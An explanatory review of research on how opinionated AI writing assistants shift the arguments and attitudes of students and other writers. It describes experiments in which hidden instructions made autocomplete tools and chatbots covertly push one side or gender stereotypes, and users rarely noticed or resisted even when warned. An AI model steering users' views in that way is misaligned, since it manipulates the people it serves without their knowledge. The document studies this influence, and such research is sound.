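# How opinionated AI systems shape the arguments in student essays, and whether students come to reason alike

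## What an essay shows, and how an AI system can enter the argument

An opinionated AI system is one whose output favours some views or framings over others, whether because someone set it up that way or because of its training. Students now routinely write essays with such systems. ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. A student who asks one for help may get back a corrected comma or a finished essay with a conclusion the student had never considered. Researchers want to know how this affects students' claims and beliefs, and whether people who consult the same few systems come to argue alike.

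Teachers set essays to make students work through a question and to get evidence of how well they can reason. Assessment validity concerns how far a mark supports a conclusion about the student's reasoning.

### The parts of an argument

An argumentative essay answers a disputed question and defends that answer, which is called the claim or main argument. Writing teachers also call it the thesis. *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes* (Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues, 2026) defines the thesis as the main claim "asserted provisionally early in the paper". Reasons support the claim, and evidence supports the reasons. A counterargument is a reason for the other side, which the writer raises to answer or partly concede. Each separate reason, piece of evidence or qualification counts as a sub-argument. An essay's stance is the side it takes and how strongly it takes it, so two writers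 can share a stance but give entirely different reasons.

Suppose three students answer the prompt "Should schools use standardised tests?" without AI. Ines writes that they should not, because test practice crowds out other subjects. As evidence, she says her own school drops music every spring. She admits that parents need some way to compare schools, but replies that inspectors can provide it. Daniel is in favour of tests because teachers mark unevenly, and the same standard of work earned him a C at one school and an A at the next. He answers the objection that anyone can have a bad day by saying that pupils could resit. Farah wants tests as one measure among several. A reading test showed that her brother had a difficulty his teachers had missed, but she would not have wanted the score to decide his next school.

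All three students now have a chatbot. Farah uses it to check her spelling. Ines asks it for ideas and gets a list: tests provide a common yardstick, they favour families who can pay for coaching, they narrow teaching, and schools should therefore combine them with coursework. She builds her essay on the list and concludes, as Farah did, that tests should be one measure among several, but privately she still wants tests abolished. Daniel pastes in his draft and asks for improvements. The reply includes the point about coaching, which he deletes, so his essay keeps its original claim and reason. But the point bothers him, and by the end of the week he no longer believes what he handed in.

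### Four questions that come apart

An essay doesn't always show what its writer believes. Ines changed her essay but not her opinion, so someone judging by the essay would wrongly conclude that she had changed her mind. Daniel did change his mind, but his essay stayed the same, so the same reader would miss it. Researchers therefore use separate questions to measure an attitude shift, which is a change in what a person reports believing.

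Similarity is a property of the whole set of essays. Farah's argument has not changed, but it stands out less because Ines has reached the same conclusion. This loss of variety is called homogenisation, and it can affect conclusions without affecting reasons. Ines and Farah now share a conclusion, but Ines now writes about coaching and Farah still writes about her brother. Similarity cannot change unless at least one essay does, but every essay can change without making the set more or less varied. If Ines and Daniel had swapped arguments, the class would be as varied as before.

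The remaining question is what the student can do unaided. If Daniel consults the chatbot every week for a year, his essays in June may read like his essays in September, with his opinions unchanged and the class no more uniform, even though his ability to find a counterargument on his own has weakened. That ability may also have grown, because he has seen so many counterarguments. Only a task done without AI would show which had happened.

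The gap between text and ability does not necessarily mean that the student is weak. Piotrowska (2026), in *AI's fluency is eroding students' intellectual confidence*, recounts how a colleague at Imperial College London realised that several postgraduate applicants were reading out AI-generated answers in online interviews. The colleague invited them to come in person, found them less smooth but still capable, and admitted them. This is a second-hand anecdote in an opinion piece, but it suggests that people sometimes borrow fluent text even when they have something of their own to offer.

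### Where a system's leanings come from

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next and adding one. That alone does not make a helpful assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large model with only this basic training, which was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then ran on to the governor of Florida and scraps of web text. A model with further training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Part of that further training is preference training. People compare alternative answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model towards answers with a high predicted score. The adjustment works on whole responses, and Lambert describes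 its effect as largely stylistic. But a response to an essay question also contains a selection of reasons and perhaps a verdict, so the raters' preferences can affect those too.

According to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour conventional answers that the model was already likely to give before preference training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A perfect prediction of their preferences would therefore have the same bias, and collecting more ratings does not remove it. This is one reason to expect different students to receive similar arguments, but it is only a tendency. In the paper's own experiments, which trained models on example texts rather than preferences, some models produced too little variety and others too much, depending on the model and the data.

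A default stance is the position a system takes, or its habit of taking none, when the user hasn't asked for a particular view. The advice Ines got, to combine tests with coursework, would be an example. The case is different if a company that sells test-preparation courses builds a homework chatbot and instructs it to defend testing. Anthropic says its Claude models have to weigh the wishes of Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the models, and the end users. Any of the three might steer an answer to one side. A default can also arise without anyone choosing it. Anthropic concedes in its constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave, that training is difficult and that the model's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

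### Measuring likeness with embeddings

Reading a thousand essays for overlapping reasons is slow, so researchers often use embedding similarity instead. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the usual score compares the directions in which two lists point:

similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Texts whose lists point the same way score 1.

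A simple model might give each essay two numbers, one that rises with talk of exams and marks and one that rises with talk of money and families. An essay that favours tests because they give poor children a fair chance gets (4, 3). An essay that opposes tests because they deny poor children a fair chance gets (3, 4). Both pairs have length 5 as vectors, so their similarity score is (4×3 + 3×4) / 25, or 0.96. A third essay also favours tests but deals only with uneven marking, and it gets (5, 0). Its score against the first essay, which it agrees with, is (5×4 + 0×3) / 25, or 0.80, lower than the score for the two essays that disagree.

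Real models use far longer lists, which could record stance somewhere, but in practice they record it weakly. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, describe models of this kind as excellent at grouping texts by topic and poor at separating opposed views. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments that supported it, or arguments that attacked it. With the best of the three models, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but the wrong side. Deleting the word that specified the side hardly changed the scores. Retraining cut this error to 2%, but on one test set it raised the share of results with the right stance and the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%.

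The same weakness applies to comparing essays, although the 39.7% figure does not carry over directly because it comes from a different task, searching for short arguments. If a class's essays become more similar on this score, the students may still be disagreeing, but in the same vocabulary. To show that students reason alike, a study also has to count their reasons and stances.

### How many students use AI, and at what stage

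*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), published by the think tank the Higher Education Policy Institute, reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in Britain. It found that 94% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. When asked what they had ever used it for, 61% said explaining concepts, 49% summarising an article, 40% suggesting research ideas and 39% structuring their thoughts. A quarter had put AI text into their work after editing it, and only 12% had included it directly, though that was up from 3% in 2024. Students therefore report getting help with ideas and structure far more often than pasting in AI prose. The figures for each use count students who tried it once along with those who do it every week, and people may under-report what they think is cheating.

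Logs of actual use avoid both difficulties. For *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025) had 77 US college students write a short essay on automation in an online editor with a built-in ChatGPT, and recorded every query and keystroke. The task, taken from the US college entrance test ACT, supplied three perspectives and required students to state their own and relate it to at least one of the three. The researchers sorted 320 queries by stage of writing. Thirty-five students asked for help with planning, 10 with turning their own ideas into text, and 34 with reviewing. Forty-two asked for whole passages or essays, 15 submitted an essay written entirely by ChatGPT, and six never used it.

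The wording of the queries shows which part of the argument a student was handing over. One student had a claim but lacked support for it, and wrote "Give me reasons why automation is actually good for society". Another pasted in the assignment question, asking for the claim as well. A third asked for an essay on automation from "a dystopian view". Any one-sidedness in the result came from that request, so it would be a mistake to count it as the system's default stance. Students with little confidence in their writing asked more often for help with wording and review, but confidence did not predict how often students asked for ideas.

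The setting probably inflated the wholesale use. Participants had about half an hour, nothing at stake but a raffle for a $10 gift card, and GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. Most were also light users. The median student made two queries in *NIRVANA* (Jelson, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the public release of the same data.

Madsen Hardy and colleagues studied six sections of first-year writing courses at Boston University. The instructors taught students to use ChatGPT critically and allowed up to half of a submitted paper to be AI text. Fifty of the 89 students agreed to share their papers, and 34 shared chat logs.

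| Kind of request | Madsen Hardy and colleagues: 290 prompts, taught course | Jelson and colleagues: 320 queries, half-hour essay |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, information, outlines | 47.6% | 24.7% |
| Drafting | 18.6% | 49.7% |
| Feedback and editing | 34.5% | 25.6% |

The categories match only roughly. Half of the Boston figure for ideas and information is requests for explanations, and the drafting figure for the half-hour essay includes requests to redo text that ChatGPT had already produced. The difference in drafting is still large, and the most likely explanations are instruction, real marks, and the fact that the Boston students were volunteers from classes they had joined knowing that AI would be included.

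In the Boston papers, 8.2% of the words came from ChatGPT, and 26 of the 50 students included no ChatGPT text. Half of the AI text was discussion, analysis or synthesis, the parts of a paper that make up its argument. The students marked the text themselves, putting what ChatGPT had generated in blue and leaving anything it had only inspired or revised in black. The 8.2% therefore depends on their honesty and counts only generated wording.

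Stages also overlap in practice. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of an elite American college, quotes a student who liked to begin from an AI draft because "it feels easier to edit something already written and make it my own". That student judges the claim and reasons after the system has supplied them. Editing can also change the argument. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a request to "combine this insight with the other insight" among its examples of requests for polish, though it asks for a new reason as well as better wording.

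Whoever marks the essay sees little of this. *Understanding How Students use ChatGPT in Writing and How Instructors Perceive it* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, starts from this imbalance. Jelson and colleagues point out that even a complete keystroke log cannot show whether a sentence a student typed was the student's own thought or a rewording of something ChatGPT had just produced. One of their participants asked ChatGPT for an entire essay, copied none of it, and began typing a different text almost at once.

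## Experiments with writing assistants set to take a side

Students choose what to ask a chatbot, so an essay may agree with a chatbot's answer only because the student went looking for that answer. To find out whether an assistant changes what people argue, researchers have to choose the assistant for each writer. They randomly assign writers to an assistant that favours one side, one that favours the other, or none, and then compare what the groups write and believe. Since the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference too large to be chance must come from the assistant.

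### Is social media good for society?

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes the first large experiment of this kind on a public issue. Earlier work had shown only that slanted suggestions could make a film or restaurant review more positive or negative. The team recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. Of these, 507 wrote alone, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that opposed it.

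The assistant ran on GPT-3 and worked like the autocomplete in an email program. About a second and a half after a writer paused, grey text began to appear at the cursor, continuing the writer's sentence. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different suggestion, or keep typing.

The researchers used two hidden instructions to make the suggestions one-sided. They put the first before the writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. But when a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 continued the writer's argument, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters checked a sample of the suggestions and found that 86% of the complete sentences took the intended side, compared with only 62% of the suggestions that finished a sentence the writer had begun.

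To measure the effect on the text, 500 other people labelled the sentences of the posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. People who wrote alone were slightly critical, with 38% of their sentences arguing that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. Compared with them, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

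The researchers also scored each sentence 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for anything else. Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 towards its side. To judge whether such a difference is large, researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Here that gives 0.29 / 0.58, or 0.5.

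Convenience played a part in the shift but does not seem to explain all of it. Participants earned $1.50 whatever they wrote, so they may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The shift was 0.38 among people who spent less than 160 seconds on their posts, but it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, and participants typed 63% of all sentences without accepting any suggestions. The comparison by writing time is weaker evidence than the main result because people chose how long to spend.

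Later in the session, participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Attitudes shifted by d = 0.22 with that assistant and d = 0.19 with the critical one, less than half the effect on the posts. Some participants must have been like Ines, whose essay changed although her opinion did not.

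Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their prior opinions only after the task, because people who have just declared a view may feel bound to defend it. The assistant affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but it cannot show which individuals changed their minds, and any figure that divides participants into those who agreed with their assistant and those who didn't is approximate.

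### Standardised tests and four political questions

Much of the same team filled this gap with two further experiments on 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

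In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing, the same subject that Ines, Daniel and Farah had. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. Another group wrote without autocomplete after reading a list of the assistant's arguments. Everyone then gave an opinion on testing in a survey, with the question hidden among unrelated ones.

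People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than those who had written alone. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the scale as 1 for no to 5 for yes, with 3 for "not sure". An average shift of half a point could mean that half the people moved one step, for example from "not sure" to the mildest yes, and the rest didn't move.

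The list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, which suggests that the arguments alone don't explain the autocomplete's effect. But the groups differed in more than whether they saw the arguments while writing. The list appeared once, at the beginning, while the suggestions appeared repeatedly when people paused, each fitted to the sentence in progress. People therefore probably spent more time on the suggestions and saw them just when they needed something to write.

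The researchers became more careful about this result. In the preprint, they concluded that the influence came partly from people putting biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they conclude only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain it. The later wording is better because the assistant's stronger effect compared with a list shows that access is not the full explanation, but does not show what the rest of the explanation is.

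For the second experiment, the team asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote on one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, unlike people who wrote alone.

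The death penalty is a harder test than social media because many Americans have already made up their minds about it. Jakesch and colleagues had picked social media partly because few people hold entrenched views on it. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that the team had also seen the effect on another topic in an early repeat of the 2023 experiment, so the effect does not depend on one well-chosen question.

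### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of the people given suggestions on testing accepted none of them, but Dolan reports that their opinions also shifted. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports the same result for all the topics. The same thing seems to have happened to Daniel, who deleted the point about coaching from his draft but came to agree with it anyway.

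The refusers selected themselves, so their average can differ from the control group's even if the assistant has no effect. Suppose 100 people get the assistant, 50 of them at 4 on the scale and 50 at 2, and it changes nobody's mind. Their average is 3, the same as the control group's. Now suppose 30 of them refuse every suggestion, mostly supporters of testing who had plenty to say without help, so that 25 are at 4 and 5 are at 2. The refusers average 3.67, and the assistant seems to have raised their support by two-thirds of a point. If instead 25 of the 30 are at 2, and refused because they disagreed, the average is 2.33 and the assistant seems to have lowered their support by the same amount.

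It's more likely that most of the refusers were opponents. In the social media experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with their assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened with testing, the comparison understates how far the refusers moved. The four-topic experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers could compare each person's answer with the one they had given weeks before. But people who refuse every suggestion may differ from others in how easily they change their minds, so we can't infer from their shift what would have happened if everyone had refused.

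### Conversation instead of autocomplete

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats chat with a version of GPT-3.5 made liberal, conservative or neutral by hidden instructions. This is closer to how students usually get explanations and ideas from AI, which is by asking a chatbot. Participants had to send at least three messages and sent five on average.

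In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics before and after asking the model about them. One topic was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve and that conservatives tend to support. Participants moved towards the model's side, even though more than 80% of opening questions simply asked what the topic was and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion.

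The team used a regression to estimate how each model changed the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion, compared with the neutral model. On topics that conservatives usually support, the conservative model multiplied those odds by about 2.7 among Democrats (coefficient 0.98). The liberal model lowered the odds, multiplying them by about 0.43 among Democrats (coefficient −0.85) and 0.45 among Republicans (coefficient −0.79). The conservative model had no clear effect on Republicans, perhaps because they already agreed with its position.

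On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model again had a strong effect on both parties, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral model, which had seemed a suitable control because it declined to take a side on 76% of the questions in a standard political test, also moved both parties in a liberal direction. Explaining a new subject can apparently shift opinion even when nobody has asked for a slant, so it is hard to find a truly neutral assistant for comparison.

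In the other task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money among four services. They showed the model their plan, discussed its feedback and then submitted a final version. Here 48% asked for the model's opinion. The changes were largest when the model's politics were opposed to the participant's:

| Average change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
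|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The last Republican figure is small enough to be due to chance. Fisher and colleagues write in their discussion that people whose model shared their politics shifted even more strongly, but this is hard to reconcile with these numbers or with the conservative model's lack of effect on Republicans.

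The researchers also classified the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, such as appeals to authority or repetition, and found no significant difference between the biased models and the neutral one. The models differed in which aspects of the question their answers covered. The conservative model's answers focused on citizens' safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal model's on fairness and vulnerable residents. A student who checked such an answer for loaded language or bad logic could easily find nothing wrong with it, because the bias was in the choice of considerations.

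Nobody in this experiment wrote an essay, so people's views can shift without their putting an argument into their own prose, though doing so may add to the shift. The chat study differs from the autocomplete studies in its topics, scales and length of contact, so we cannot fairly say which kind of tool persuades more.

### Awareness and warnings

About three-quarters of the people given a slanted autocomplete assistant in the 2026 experiments called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports. In the social media experiment, 10% of the people who agreed with their assistant said it was not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called it balanced.

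The question asks about two things at once, so participants who thought the suggestions one-sided but sensible had no good way of saying so. Other answers support the same conclusion, though. Only about a third of participants who agreed with their assistant thought it had inspired or changed their argument, as did a fifth of those who disagreed with it.

Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told AIhub that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". Interviews by Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, help explain why. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then played the session back and asked what they had been thinking at each suggestion. The writers felt in charge because they could refuse or edit any suggestion. One writer, who had drifted away from a neutral position, said "I have my free will, I hope". The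 writers did control each sentence, but not which ideas the assistant suggested.

In the four-topic experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's slant before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. They had expected the warnings to help because similar ones had worked against misinformation. Warnings should also help if people are influenced because they don't notice the slant.

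Accounts differ on what the warning said. Science News likens it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which people have learned to ignore. Dolan and Naaman describe a plain statement that the assistant was biased, and the failure of such a warning would be more surprising. But even a writer who is told plainly that the suggestions favour testing still has to think of the case against it, without knowing what the assistant left out or how far to correct for its bias. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better beside each suggestion, which would need a separate experiment to test.

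Fisher and colleagues found that slanted models influenced people who noticed the bias for themselves about as much as those who did not. Just over half of the people given a slanted model said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. This comparison is weaker evidence than the warning experiment, in which warnings were assigned at random. People judged the bias after the conversation, which could have affected both their judgement and their opinion, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference.

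General knowledge of AI seemed to make people slightly harder to sway. Democrats who rated their knowledge of AI above average shifted their opinions less on the conservative topics, and there were faint signs of the same pattern in two of the budget areas. Fisher and colleagues recommend AI education partly on this basis. The evidence is weak because participants rated their own knowledge, the pattern appeared in only some of the comparisons, and people who know more about AI may be harder to persuade for other reasons.

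### Three explanations for the attitude shift

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the effect because older psychology research had shown that changing what people write can change what they think. Psychologists have at least three explanations for this.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having done something that conflicts with one's beliefs. Suppose Ines, who wants tests abolished, accepts a string of the assistant's suggestions and ends up with an essay in favour of tests. She cannot easily disown the essay, but she can soften her opinion to fit it. On this account, opinions should change most among people who wrote against their own view and hardly at all among those who already agreed with the assistant, since they have nothing to reconcile. The discomfort should also be greater when people feel that they wrote freely, because someone told what to write has an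 excuse.

Self-perception theory holds that people often work out their own attitudes much as an observer would, by looking at what they have done, so attitudes can change without discomfort. A student who has never thought about testing might write an essay in favour of it and, when asked her opinion, conclude that she supports it. If this is right, people with no settled view should shift most, and a more slanted essay should produce a larger shift. A neutral essay would give the student no basis for inferring an attitude.

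In biased scanning, someone who writes for one side searches their memory for reasons on that side, and those reasons come to mind when they answer the survey. Farah might think of three more pupils whose difficulties a test had revealed and never think of the music lessons that Ines's school cancels. This could happen even if she accepted none of the assistant's suggestions, as long as they had started her search. Her opinion should shift less if something reminded her of the other side before she gave it.

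The results for people who accepted no suggestions give some support to biased scanning, because these people had no borrowed sentences to reconcile with their beliefs or to learn their attitudes from. But they could still have put the assistant's ideas into their own words. Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the social media experiment, sorting the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics. When writers had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were about four times as high. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when counting only the words they had typed themselves.

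Part of that association may come from writers influencing the suggestions. The assistant continued the writer's text, so someone who had already started on bullying would get suggestions about bullying. But the interviews show that the assistant also influenced writers. One said they would never have thought of misinformation and hate speech without it. Another disliked the favourable suggestions so much that they took up a topic the assistant had raised and argued the opposite. If refusers' essays were slanted in such ways, refusers too could have tried to stay consistent with what they had written or inferred their opinions from it, so all three explanations are possible again.

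The list's weaker effect seems to count against biased scanning, since a list also makes one side's reasons easier to remember. But reading four arguments differs from searching one's memory for support for them, sentence after sentence. Bhat and colleagues estimate that people with an assistant spent at least 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions, out of an average writing time of about 250 seconds. One person they interviewed said the suggestions had turned attention to the drawbacks of social media, and then "I started thinking less about the pros". This closely matches what biased scanning predicts, though it is one person's recollection.

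Baseline opinions don't show whether dissonance caused the shift either. Dissonance theory predicts that opponents of the assistant's side will move furthest, but they could do so whatever the cause, because they start near the bottom of the five-point scale and have the most room to move up.

Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether the suggestions had swayed writers by containing good arguments. They doubted that this fully explained the effect, because the posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence and did not favour it more strongly as the writers saw more suggestions. Writers may also have deferred to the assistant as an apparent expert, since even when it contradicted their views, only 15% said that it lacked knowledge or expertise.

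Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. An experiment designed to do so could ask half the writers to list reasons for the other side just before the survey. If their opinions moved back even though their essays were as slanted as everyone else's, that would support biased scanning. The result would also be useful to teachers, who could ask students for such a list whichever assistant they had used.

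### From online adults to students

The participants in all these studies were adults who had signed up for paid research online. They had no reading list, teacher or mark to consider. In the social media experiment, their average age was 38 and the task took about six minutes. A student who has a week to read several articles has more reasons of her own to weigh against a suggestion. But students often write about subjects they first encountered that month, and Fisher and colleagues found shifts of opinion among people who knew nothing about the topic beforehand.

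*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 123 undergraduates in a university lab. Each wrote a career plan of at least 200 words for a fictional student, based on a biography that varied only in whether the name and pronouns were male or female. Some participants worked without AI, while the rest had to consult a chatbot at least three times. The chatbot had neutral instructions for some of these participants and, for the others, hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones.

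Of the essays written with the biased chatbot, 71% recommended a job that matched the stereotype, compared with 45% of those written without AI and 39% of those written with the neutral chatbot. The reasons in the essays also changed. The researchers used a classifier to count the sentences that described someone as independent, driven or successful. In essays about women, such sentences made up 63% of the total without AI and 48% with the biased chatbot, while the share in essays about men hardly changed. None of the 42 students who used the biased chatbot reported noticing anything unusual.

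A slanted assistant can change both the claim and the supporting reasons in student writing. Hossain and colleagues also suggest that the students may have internalised the stereotypes. But they did not measure the students' attitudes, and a student could recommend nursing to a fictional woman without believing anything new about women. These experiments found shifts in students' essays and in adults' opinions, but none measured the opinions of students writing for a course.

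Some evidence also suggests that the slant has to be strong to affect what people write. Hossain and colleagues describe an earlier study of German-language peer reviews in which neither the AI suggestions nor the students' writing had measurable gender bias. They also cite a study of story writing in which one-word suggestions that ran against gender stereotypes failed to remove the stereotypes from people's stories. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which deals with word-level suggestions, cites research in which longer suggestions may have had more influence on the opinions people expressed.

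In all the experiments that produced a shift, the model had instructions to take a side, and nearly all its suggestions favored that side. Ordinary assistants usually have weaker, less consistent leanings, but they have far more opportunities to influence students. A student may consult one every day for years, while the participants used theirs once. Participants answered the attitude surveys in the same session as the writing or chatting, so the results show an immediate change of opinion but not whether it lasts.

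Students' opinions, like their essays, can all shift toward the assistant's side without becoming more alike. If three students at 2, 3 and 4 on an opinion scale each move up half a point, they are as far apart as before. Their opinions converge only if the students furthest from that side move toward it more than the others do.

The best evidence on variety in these experiments is about topics. Bhat and colleagues plotted every sentence from the social media posts on a map, using embeddings to place similar sentences close together. Sentences written without an assistant were spread over the whole map. Those written with the critical assistant clustered on one side, around subjects such as addiction and loneliness, and those written with the favourable assistant clustered on the other. A flat map distorts distances, and two people can write about addiction for different reasons. But the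 result suggests that if one school gave its pupils the favourable assistant and another the critical one, the essays would cover a narrower range of topics within each school and differ more between the two.

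## The opinions ordinary AI systems bring, and who sets them

The assistants in those experiments took a side because researchers had told them to. Most students use ordinary chatbots, so the results matter for their essays only if those chatbots lean as well. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sending ten language models hundreds of thousands of requests for help writing about political issues. Most earlier tests used multiple-choice questionnaires, but a model's answers to these often differ from the positions it takes in longer texts, the kind students ask for.

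### Requests that name no side

The team began with 1.77 million opening messages from real chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4 to find the messages about politics, grouped similar ones with embeddings, and turned the groups into 212 issues, including "the legalization of marijuana" and "the Yugoslav Wars". Four graduate students then removed the issue and any hint of a side from the messages that asked for help with writing, but kept everything else, including misspellings. A request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", followed by a blank.

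The researchers worded each of the 212 issues in three ways, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining these wordings with all 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates in their experiments, for a total of 636,000 prompts.

Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored the stance of each response from 1 (only the favourable side) to 5 (only the unfavourable side). A score of 2 or 4 means that the response mostly gives one side but briefly mentions the other, and 3 means that it is neutral or balanced. Refusals have their own label. To check the scores, the lead author labelled 900 responses by hand. Llama often confused responses that gave only one side with those that mostly did, but it mistook one side for the other just five times.

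### Where the models lean

Röttger and colleagues say a model has a default stance on an issue when at least half of its responses to the neutral wording get the same score. By that measure, all ten models had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues, though it was often neutral. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had one on 180 issues. It was neutral on 69, favourable on 67 and unfavourable on 44. Few people would object to some of these leanings, because 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Even if the model took a side on all 25, it also took a side on 86 others, about two-fifths of the list. Those include cutting carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language, which the model nearly always supported but Americans disagree about.

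Two of the issues also appeared in the experiments with slanted assistants. GPT-4o-mini was almost always neutral on the impact of social media on society, so an ordinary assistant would probably have given Jakesch and colleagues' participants a balanced text. On the death penalty, however, the largest model from each of the six developers scored about −0.5 on a scale from −1 (every text against) to +1 (every text in favour). These models leaned against the death penalty, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues' assistant did, but less consistently than a model instructed to oppose it.

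The researchers also compared the models with American voters, using 20 issues on which visitors to the website iSideWith had voted yes or no. On the same scale, GPT-4o-mini was on average 0.27 away from Democratic voters and 0.81 away from Republican voters, and the other models were similar. The comparison is imperfect because voters could not answer "neutral", so a model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 and look closest to whichever party was more evenly split. But balance cannot explain the result for same-sex marriage, where the models scored between +0.91 and +0.95 and Republican voters scored −0.24. Röttger and colleagues suggest that training a model to encourage fairness and kindness could have the same effect as setting out to favour a party, so the result does not mean that a developer did so.

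A student might hope to escape one chatbot's leanings by switching to another. To see how much difference this would make, the researchers compared how often each pair of models gave each score, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p and q are the two models' shares of responses with a given score, m is the average of the two shares, and the sums run over all the scores. The result is 0 if the two models' shares are identical and 1 if they have no scores in common. If one model writes 60% favourable and 40% neutral texts and another writes 80% and 20%, the result is about 0.035. Averaged over the issues, the result for even the least similar pair of models was below 0.03. The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, on which the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were less critical than the rest. So if half a class used one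 of these models and half used another, the two halves would get much the same stance on most issues, though possibly with different reasons for it, which IssueBench does not measure.

The neutral wordings may exaggerate the leanings, because it is hard to write against "helping the homeless", whatever one thinks of a particular policy. *Templated or fully Synthetic* (2026), a small study of three policy issues and three conflicts, found that fill-in-the-blank prompts overstated a model's leaning in the direction of the words in the blank. The prompts it compared included requests for information and opinions as well as for help with writing. IssueBench is in English, and the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) used the same method in English and Chinese and found that leanings varied with both the language and the developer's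 country.

### Defaults about food and festivals

A model also defaults to certain examples and certain ways of explaining them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for leave. 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, and the others wrote without them.

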